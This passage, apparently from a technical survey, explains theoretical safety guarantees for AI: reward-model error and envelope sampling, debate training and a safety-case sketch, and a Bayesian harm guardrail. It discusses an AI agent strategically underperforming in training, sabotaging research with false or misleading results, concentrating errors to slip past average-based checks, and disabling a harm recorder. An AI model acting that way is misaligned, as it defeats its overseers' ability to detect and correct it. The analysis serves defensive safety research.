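A reward model can also have large errors and cause no regret, as long as it still ranks the best response first. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore treats prompts separately according to how far the best response is ahead of the next best. A more accurate reward model may also train the policy more slowly than a less accurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such pairs exist for almost any two levels of accuracy. The slower model scores the starting policy's responses too similarly, which gives training a weak signal.

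### Which responses to label

If a reward model overrates rare responses, more labels help only if they cover those responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes coverage as an "amplification factor" for reward error when the trained policy visits regions that are rare in the data. One remedy is to give more weight to the comparisons that resemble the current policy's output, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives an error bound for this method. Reweighting adds no new comparisons, however, so responses missing from the data remain uncovered.

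Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose new responses for people to label. In their theoretical case, the model has K different harmful responses with a combined probability of ε. Sampling from the starting model takes on the order of K·ln(K)/ε labels to find nearly all of them. Their method, envelope sampling, takes on the order of K·ln(K), and no way of choosing samples does better. Envelope sampling favours responses that training could make common, including those that are rare even after training on the uncorrected reward.

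One experiment used 58 trivia questions in which the user voices a wrong belief. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the reward came from an AI judge prompted to favour agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on samples from the starting model still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those samples were correct. With 256 labels from envelope sampling instead, the error rate was 2.1%. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 samples with envelope sampling, compared with more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

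In another experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a stronger model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the starting model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The completeness score rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the difference. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians. The theory behind the method also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say one typically cannot verify.

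## Debate training and its "asymptotic guarantee"

Reward models depend on evaluators who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some answers, such as a large change to a complex program, may take more time or skill to check than any evaluator has. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which is right, and the verdict becomes the training reward. In 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched an argument that such training could make an AI system safe enough for some uses. The argument relies on an "asymptotic guarantee", and most of it concerns what else a developer would have to show before the guarantee applied to an actual system.

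### Arguments that nobody can refute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has changed a large program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which calls a software library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without reading the program.

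A debate like this follows one branch of a large tree. If every claim rests on ten others and the debate goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

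Real debaters have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit. Irving said in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that when Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems at OpenAI, one winning strategy was a complicated false argument in which neither debater could find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that this number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again, and after a few rounds the opponent has almost certainly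 guessed wrong.

### Two meanings of "asymptotic guarantee"

UK AISI's May 2025 research agenda defines asymptotic guarantees as proofs that a process with "enough resources" will produce a system that meets some specification. These resources include human data quality, training time and neural network capacity. As with pointwise consistency, some amount must be enough, but the definition does not require anyone to know how much.

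*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses "asymptotic guarantee" differently, to mean "an argument that high performance during training implies (approximate) alignment". It came out in the same month, and most of its authors worked at the same institute.

The two definitions require different evidence. Under the agenda's definition, a developer knows what went into training and has to find out whether it was enough. Under the safety case's definition, a developer observes how well the trained system plays the debate game and infers how often it is right. The second argument can apply to a single finite run because its premise is about the system the run produced. But the premise is hard to establish, since "high performance" here means close to the best any policy could achieve.

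Neither group proposes to rely on a theorem alone. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the approach as a middle way between testing alone and a full proof that a model is safe. Theorists prove that the game is safe at equilibrium, and experimenters gather evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and other researchers launched in 2026, notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms have asymptotic guarantees but neural networks do not. It aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not asymptotic guarantees for neural networks. It adds that debate is useless if the safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them.

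A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their case has four claims:

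1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate bounded during deployment.
4. The setting tolerates that error rate.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

At an equilibrium, neither debater can raise its average payoff by changing its policy. The equilibrium is local if no small change helps, and global if no change of any size does. To show that a particular run reached an equilibrium, a developer would need an upper limit on how much either trained debater could still gain.

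Buhl and colleagues expect a proof that efficient debaters at equilibrium exist. As evidence that training has converged, they suggest diminishing returns from further training and a check that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. This evidence supports at most a local equilibrium. Their "weak evidence" for a global one is that equilibria are quick to compute in tabular games, where one can list every situation and move. Debate between language models is not such a game, and they say it remains quite uncertain whether standard training could find the equilibrium in a realistic time.

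Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that diminishing returns can mean little. In their simplest example, a debater called the Proposer chooses an answer to a single yes-or-no question and one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the opponent replies, but if the Proposer uses the weak one, the opponent's reply decides the verdict. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is strong. It picks a combination of answer and argument at random, keeps it as long as it wins and tries another when it loses.

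Suppose the opponent always replies in the Proposer's favour. The Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, it wins every debate and never changes, so it keeps giving the wrong answer while its training curve looks perfect.

Any opponent loses every round against an irrefutable argument, so even this seemingly absurd one is optimal by the usual criterion of worst-case losses. Lechner and colleagues propose judging opponents instead by regret, the losses they could have avoided. An opponent that minimises regret always replies against the Proposer, which then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But in another of their examples, debaters that minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate are wrong at most once.

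Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, their term for strategic underperformance. A model might avoid trying certain strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. The training curve would still level off. They therefore want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. They have some early ideas, several of which involve examining the network's internals, but they say they don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap. They say their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this step is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence for it blank.

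### What prover-estimator debate proves

The second claim needs a game that rewards correct answers even when debaters can obfuscate. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right.

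Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. The obfuscation therefore gains the prover little.

This also lets an estimator cast doubt on a correct argument, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake is enough, and ρ is 50.

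Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is wrong on fewer than 5ε of questions at an approximate equilibrium, on two conditions:

- Neither debater could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing its policy, where d is the depth of the debate.
- On all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, the argument is stable, and on all but the same share some available prover can answer every subclaim.

This is an explicit formula, not a limit. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, it guarantees an error rate below 5%. But this requires the possible gain to be under 0.0000024, when payoffs range from −1 to 1, and each assumption to fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

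The theorem also suggests a test of the finished run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. In the example, one percentage point of accuracy changes the highest payoff a prover can get against a good estimator by 0.0000024. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of more than a trillion debates for measuring the average that precisely at 95% confidence, though fewer are enough if payoffs vary little.

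The test also requires a good estimator, and the theorem shows only that one exists. The proof constructs one, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can carry out the construction, because each step needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q is a small constant, but with 99 studies the factor would be about 10^89.

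An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the revision appeared in July 2026. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's claim even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

### A stronger guarantee for the same problems

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every prover there is an estimator that does well against it, on average over questions. The estimator can depend on the prover, so if training changes the prover, the old estimator may no longer be good enough.

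Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their protocol prescribes one opponent strategy that does well against every prover, and on each question separately. The prover says which subclaims are true. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

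Suppose the prover says that two thirds of 99 papers support a claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support don't support it, so an opponent that picks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim. A debate with five such levels has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing the prover. About 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it, whereas the full tree has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

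Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only query human judgement, and knows nothing about the structure of that judgement, can do better by at most a constant factor. They argue that training should reach this kind of equilibrium more easily, but their theorem is about the game and doesn't show that a given run has learned to play it. The theorem also assumes that the human judgements at the bottom of the tree are correct.

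### When the judge is wrong

Buhl and colleagues treat human judgement as one of the hardest parts of their case. Because nobody can check the agent's answers directly, they compare debate with a hypothetical process that goes through every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge settle each branch. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that those answers are mostly true.

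For the second part, Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they note that judges may do worse in other fields. They do not fill in the evidence that the process is stable. They also worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, which a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss.

Lechner and colleagues give reason to doubt the expectation that random errors by judges will average out over the course of training. If a learner makes at most D mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number to the order of kD in the worst case. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large. Suppose D is 10 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 100,000 debates. Ignoring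 constants, the learner may make about 1,000 mistakes, ten times as many as the judge. Lechner and colleagues also give a learning method that makes at most 16kD mistakes on average, which would be 16,000 here.

Experiments on whether debate helps judges have had mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, early experiments showed gains when debaters had information the judge lacked, but not reliably otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, with judges who could see all the information. Debate raised a standard accuracy score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five model pairings and gave no benefit for the other two. The experiment did not test debate as a training method.

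*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward when an AI judge supplied it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that people corrected their mistakes but weaker AI judges did not. That is a problem for a safety case that relies on simulated human judges. Irving says in the 80,000 Hours interview that current models' debates lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, so we may learn little from experiments on them about the much longer debates that more capable systems could have.

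### Retraining during deployment

Even an agent that was at equilibrium in training may meet new kinds of questions in use, or behave differently once training ends. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training it on debates about its actual work. Their third claim relies on an idea from Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, who calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

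C · u · k · √T,

where u is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, T is the total number of decisions and C is a constant. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision tends to zero.

Christiano writes the bound as O(ρk√T), with ρ in place of u. This notation leaves out C, but whether the bound is useful for a given deployment depends on C. Suppose the system takes a million actions, each with a loss of at most 1, and retraining takes effect after 100 actions. If C is 1, the total loss is at most 100,000, or 10% of the worst possible. If C is 10, the bound is a million, which would hold even if every action were as bad as possible. With C still at 10, lowering the bound to 1% of the worst possible loss would take ten billion actions.

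The bound is a theorem only for convex losses, which have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex, and Christiano offers a heuristic argument that something similar should hold for them. The bound also assumes a perfect objective. Buhl and colleagues mention in a footnote that a version for debate could have an extra term, u times the equilibrium error rate times T. This term grows in proportion to T, so its average over T does not shrink with more deployment.

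A bound on total loss also does not restrict when the losses occur. In the forum exchange *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible*, one participant points out that if the losses so far are 1,000 below the bound, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without violating it. The other agrees and adds that one would have to run the system 1,001 times to be sure of a good result.

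For this claim, Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that developers have set up the continued training correctly and retrain often enough. To apply the regret bound to a particular deployment, developers would also need a value for C that holds for their network.

### A thousand errors in a million actions

Suppose the first three claims hold and the agent's error rate is 0.1%. The agent would then make about 1,000 errors in a million actions, and whether that is tolerable depends on which actions it gets wrong.

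The million actions might make up 1,000 research projects of 1,000 actions each, with ten bad actions enough to sabotage a project. At an error rate of 0.1%, each project has one error on average. If errors fall at random, the chance that a given project has ten or more is about one in nine million, and the chance that any of the 1,000 does is about 0.01%. But a system that chooses where to err could, at the same error rate, sabotage 100 projects by putting ten errors into each, or make every action in a single project a bad one.

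UK AISI points out in its agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model could control them strategically. An average error rate that is low enough to be safe when failures are random may therefore be far too high when the model chooses them.

Buhl and colleagues account for this possibility by assuming that every error has the worst possible result and that the agent is as harmful as its training allows. Their fourth claim is that even such an agent can't take enough bad actions in one project to cause unacceptable harm. They would support this claim with threat modelling to estimate how many bad actions sabotage takes, and with a calculation from the error rate. But the calculation needs a limit on errors within a single project, which an average over many projects does not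 give. Retraining could provide this limit if it catches errors quickly enough. They also assume that the agent can't coordinate across projects, and note that it might interfere with the resets.

The developers also check the finished paper separately, and use it only if it passes every one of several debates. Suppose a debate misses a random flaw 10% of the time. If the debates are independent, three debates will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the agent picks a flaw that debate always misses, running more debates doesn't help.

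Some harmful content might not count as an error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can reach the correct verdict with locally accurate statements and still influence the judge through how it frames the evidence. Buhl and colleagues also mention sabotage through claims that are misleading but not technically false. They work out only the threat from research papers and leave malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments. They say that both the third and fourth claims break down when a few errors could do great harm.

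### Criticism of the safety case approach

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some specialists in the method object to how AI researchers use it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for AI concentrate too much on the decision to deploy. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because test flights don't end in crashes. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They also report an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

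Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the debate sketch, because the sketch's central evidence is about how developers train the system. The gaps in the sketch are also marked, so it is hard to mistake for a finished case. Greenblatt's concern would apply more to a developer who filled the blank boxes with whatever evidence was available, such as a training curve that has levelled off.

Buhl and colleagues do not think that "it is currently possible to make a strong alignment argument" from their sketch, though they hope better techniques will change this. UK AISI says in its agenda that it is "currently far from" safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees, because of obfuscated arguments and exploration hacking. A year later, Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution, despite the work on prover-estimator debate. He also said that nobody could yet prove,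 even in a toy setting, that such methods would work reliably for a superintelligent model.

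## A Bayesian guardrail against harmful actions

The debate sketch is meant to show that training has made an agent safe. A guardrail instead checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove two guarantees for such a check: one that holds only after an unknown amount of data, and one that holds from the start with a stated probability but requires the guardrail to block more actions.

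### Theories, weights and harm

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the chance that an action will do harm, the other estimates can outweigh that of the member who is right. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate avoids this, but in practice some theories are much less plausible than others.

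Bayesian statistics measures the plausibility of theories with weights that add up to 1. Each theory has a prior weight before any data arrive. Its posterior weight is proportional to the prior weight times the probability of the data under that theory. The probability that a proposed action will do harm also depends on the theory. The guardrail rejects the action if this probability is above a threshold C under any sufficiently plausible theory.

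The guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm is meant to be at least as high as the probability under the true theory. Developers would not have to write down a safety rule, but they would need a source of data informative about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work.

### Safe after N observations

The first guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. It also assumes that the theories can be put in a numbered list, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true one is on the list with positive prior weight. Proposition 3.1 states that the posterior weight of the true theory then tends to 1 with probability one. This property, called posterior consistency, is the Bayesian counterpart of pointwise consistency. It implies that from some sample size N onwards, the true theory has more weight than any other.

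The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability one. The theories for which convergence fails must therefore have a combined prior weight of zero. If the theories form a numbered list and the true one has a positive weight, it can't be one of these exceptions. In an uncountable family, such as all real numbers between 0 and 1, every theory may have a weight of zero, so the argument doesn't guarantee convergence to any particular one. Bengio and colleagues call it a delicate problem to determine which theories the posterior converges to in that case.

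Proposition 3.3 applies this to harm. For each proposed action, the guardrail picks the "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. From N onwards, the cautious theory's harm probability is at least the true one. Write w* and h* for the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w′ and h′ for those of the cautious theory. Then

w* · h′ ≥ w′ · h′ ≥ w* · h*.

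The first inequality holds because the true theory now has the largest weight, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h′ ≥ h*. The same N works for every action because N depends only on the weights.

The theorem does not give a value for N, and Bengio and colleagues state that they do not handle the rate of convergence. N depends on which theory is true and on the random data drawn in the particular run, and no one can observe whether the run has passed it. They describe the result as applying "once we have seen enough i.i.d. data", where i.i.d. means drawn independently from the same distribution. Inferring that a guardrail has had enough data because its data set is very large requires a further assumption about N.

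### A cracked pipe

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Opening it has a 1% chance of causing harm if the pipe behind it is sound and a 90% chance if the pipe is cracked. The only evidence comes from a sensor that reads "high" 50% of the time on a sound pipe and 51% of the time on a cracked one. The pipe is cracked, but the prior odds are 2^20 (about a million) to one that it is sound. The guardrail rejects any action with an estimated harm probability above 5%.

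On average, each reading shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by

0.51 · ln(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 · ln(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.0002 nats,

where a nat is the unit of evidence on the natural logarithmic scale. Odds of 2^20 to one amount to 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, so it takes roughly 69,000 readings for "cracked" to become the more probable theory.

The guardrail starts rejecting the action somewhat earlier, because its cautious theory is whichever has the larger product of weight and harm. The cautious theory switches to "cracked" when the odds fall to 90 to one, after about 47,000 readings on average. Until then, the guardrail estimates the harm at 1% and lets the agent open the valve. In about one run in twenty, it would still allow this after 100,000 readings. If the sensor read "high" 50.1% of the time on a cracked pipe, all these delays would be about a hundred times as long.

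If the prior odds came from inspecting millions of pipes, opening the valve might be a reasonable risk. But a prior over theories of the world may reflect only how simple each theory is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that computes it. If the true theory's program is 20 bits longer than a false theory's, the prior favors the false theory by about a million to one.

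Bengio and colleagues mention that extra assumptions can give a convergence rate. One such assumption is that the variance of the evidence from a single observation is below a single limit for all theories. The sensor meets this condition, but the number of readings needed still depends on how similar the two theories' predictions are.

Convergence can even be slower than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that, under the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs, an agent's confidence that all its future rewards will be non-negative can grow this slowly. They rely instead on predictions about the near future, in which the agent typically becomes confident much sooner.

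### A bound that holds at every step

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. The second guarantee therefore doesn't assume independence. Each theory gives probabilities for whole sequences of observations, and its predictions may depend on all earlier observations. The true theory's weight may never approach 1, because a false theory can make the same predictions from some point on. But the true theory's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value.

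The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. W equals 1 plus the sum of each rival's weight divided by the true theory's weight. A new observation z multiplies each of these ratios by p_rival(z)/p_true(z). Averaged over the observations that the true theory allows, this factor is

Σ p_true(z) · p_rival(z)/p_true(z) = Σ p_rival(z) ≤ 1.

For example, if a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a 90% chance, heads multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and tails multiplies it by 0.2, for an average of 1. So W never increases on average, whatever has happened so far, which makes it a supermartingale.

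Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose an investor buys the stock at the start and sells if it ever reaches 20 times the purchase price. If the chance of reaching that price were above 1 in 20, the investor would make money on average, which is impossible. So W has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939, and Proposition 4.2 restates it for weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

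This covers all times at once, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers one sample size fixed in advance. If someone flips a fair coin forever and recalculates Hoeffding's 95% margin after every flip, the share of heads will, with probability one, eventually differ from one half by more than that margin. A guardrail has to decide at every step, so it needs a bound that remains valid under repeated checking.

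However, the failures that δ allows can all occur in the same runs. In an example that Bengio and colleagues use to show that their bound is tight, the true theory gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it 100%, and both predict fair coin flips from then on. With δ = 5% and a prior weight of 1% for the true theory, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.05% if the unlikely observation occurs, and stays there forever.

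### The price of never dropping the truth

Proposition 4.3 uses this result. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability among the candidate theories and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With probability 1 − δ, the quotient is at least the true harm probability at every step, because the true theory is among the candidates and its posterior weight is at least the divisor.

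With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the divisor is 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the data favour one theory almost completely, and that theory gives a 1% chance of harm, the bound is about 20,000%. Bengio and colleagues warn that the bound can be far above 100%.

In Propositions 4.4 and 4.5, the guardrail uses posterior weights only to select theories. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest harm probability among the theories it kept.

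If the cut-off α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, since the combined weight can't exceed 1. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the guardrail's estimate is at least the true harm probability for every action. The argument comes from Cohen and colleagues, who used it for a system that learns to imitate a human.

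This bound holds for finite samples, even before any data arrive. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the set initially contains all of them, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic one. It needs data only to rule out false alarms. For δ = 0.05, α must again be below about 0.00005, so a false theory typically stays in the set until the evidence against it reaches about 20,000 to one.

In the valve example, α must be below 0.05/2^20 to allow for a cracked pipe. The table compares the two guardrails and lists average numbers of readings.

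| Guardrail | If the pipe is cracked | If the pipe is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.3 | Allows the action for about 47,000 readings | Allows the action from the start |
| Proposition 4.5 | Has at least a 95% chance of never allowing it | Blocks the action for about 15,000 readings |

The delay can be much longer if the true theory is complicated and a false theory that predicts harm is simple. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and the false one takes ten, and the prior halves a theory's weight for each bit. With the same sensor, the guardrail would need about 6.9 million readings to drop the false theory.

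Setting the cut-off α also requires an estimate of the true theory's prior weight, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on this. The guarantee no longer holds if α is too high, and the guardrail blocks harmless actions for longer than necessary if α is far too low.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, because their bound does not limit how far the estimate can exceed the true harm probability. Cohen and colleagues do prove a limit on caution for their imitator, which asks a human to act when its most plausible theories disagree. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

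A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the true theory's prior weight.

They tried the imitator on a toy problem with 531,441 theories about how a travel agent picks restaurants for clients. With equal prior weights and their cut-off of 10^−14, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10^50. Asking at each of the 32,768 steps would give a sum of 32,768, so the limit rules out nothing here. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, and no client left. The simulations are therefore the only evidence that it was not too cautious.

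### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Each arm has a known subset of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at first.

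After every choice, the agent sees a noisy reward and updates its weights. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. But if a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms the agent prefers are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared the guardrails from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 with two others. One averaged the harm probability over all theories by weight. The other "cheated" by using the true theory. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes:

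- **Proposition 4.5 with a very low cut-off** rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward.
- **Proposition 4.5 with a cut-off near 1** rejected few actions, and the agent often died. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it.
- **Proposition 4.5 with middling cut-offs** performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
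- **Proposition 3.3** was about as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low cut-off, though the game violates its assumptions of independent data and distinct theories.
- **The weighted average** led to no deaths when C was small. When C was larger, the agent died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at C = 0.1. The threshold applies to single actions, and 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the risk for a full episode below 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

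In a second test, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the Proposition 4.5 estimate was at least the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 95% for α = 0.00005 but negative once α reaches 0.001. For high cut-offs, the actual frequency was well above the guarantee.

But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a high cut-off usually gave an estimate that was too low. The estimate was high enough often overall because of the less dangerous actions. This is a problem for a guardrail, which lets a dangerous action through when it underestimates the harm. If the cut-off is low enough for the theorem to apply, then with probability 1 − δ the estimate is high enough for all actions at once, including the most dangerous.

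### If the truth is not on the list

Both guarantees assume realizability, which here means that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a fair coin and two false theories. If one theory gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for either heads or tails is typical, which puts the odds at about 4 × 10^17 to one in favour of a false theory. The lead changes sides infinitely often, so the posterior never settles.

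With a cut-off of 0.00005, a lead of 25 heads is enough to drop the 40% theory. If that theory was the only one to predict that an action would do harm, the guardrail now allows the action, whatever the true risk.

Bengio and colleagues note that the first guarantee's convergence result can be adapted to independent data whose source is not on the list. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, the average evidence per observation. In the coin example, both theories are in this set. But a theory can predict observations well and still be wrong about harm, so the adaptation does not restore the harm bound. Cohen and colleagues write that the realizability assumption is "infeasible" in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match that person exactly.

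A related problem arises if the agent can tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as recording works, the two theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. If the agent disables the recorder, the data will favour the theory about records.

The second guarantee offers some protection here. Bengio and colleagues show that with a low enough cut-off, both theories are likely to stay in the set until the recorder first fails. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt without determining which theory is right.

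### Exact posteriors and limited computing power

The proofs assume exact posterior weights, which nobody can calculate for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them. They say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 would do for many purposes, but it can't show whether a theory's weight is above 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, because complete theories of the world may be too large to handle.

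Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimators can converge to the true posterior with "only" asymptotic compute, not asymptotic data. Proposition 3.1 concerns a different limit, in which the posterior itself converges to the truth as data grow. More computing power brings the estimate closer to the exact posterior for the data at hand, but if those data favour "sound pipe", the exact posterior does too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore states a later safety result relative to the posterior and treats whether the posterior is adequate for recognising real hazards as a separate question.

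## The Scientist AI Predictor: safety in the limit and at each training step

A neural network that estimates a posterior can miss a danger that the exact posterior would reveal. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio pointed out that more computation could in principle remove the network's errors. In 2026, he and his colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero published a theorem meant to cover every step of training. It bounds the chance of getting a dangerous network by the product of two numbers, but nobody can calculate either number.

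### Errors that more computation could remove

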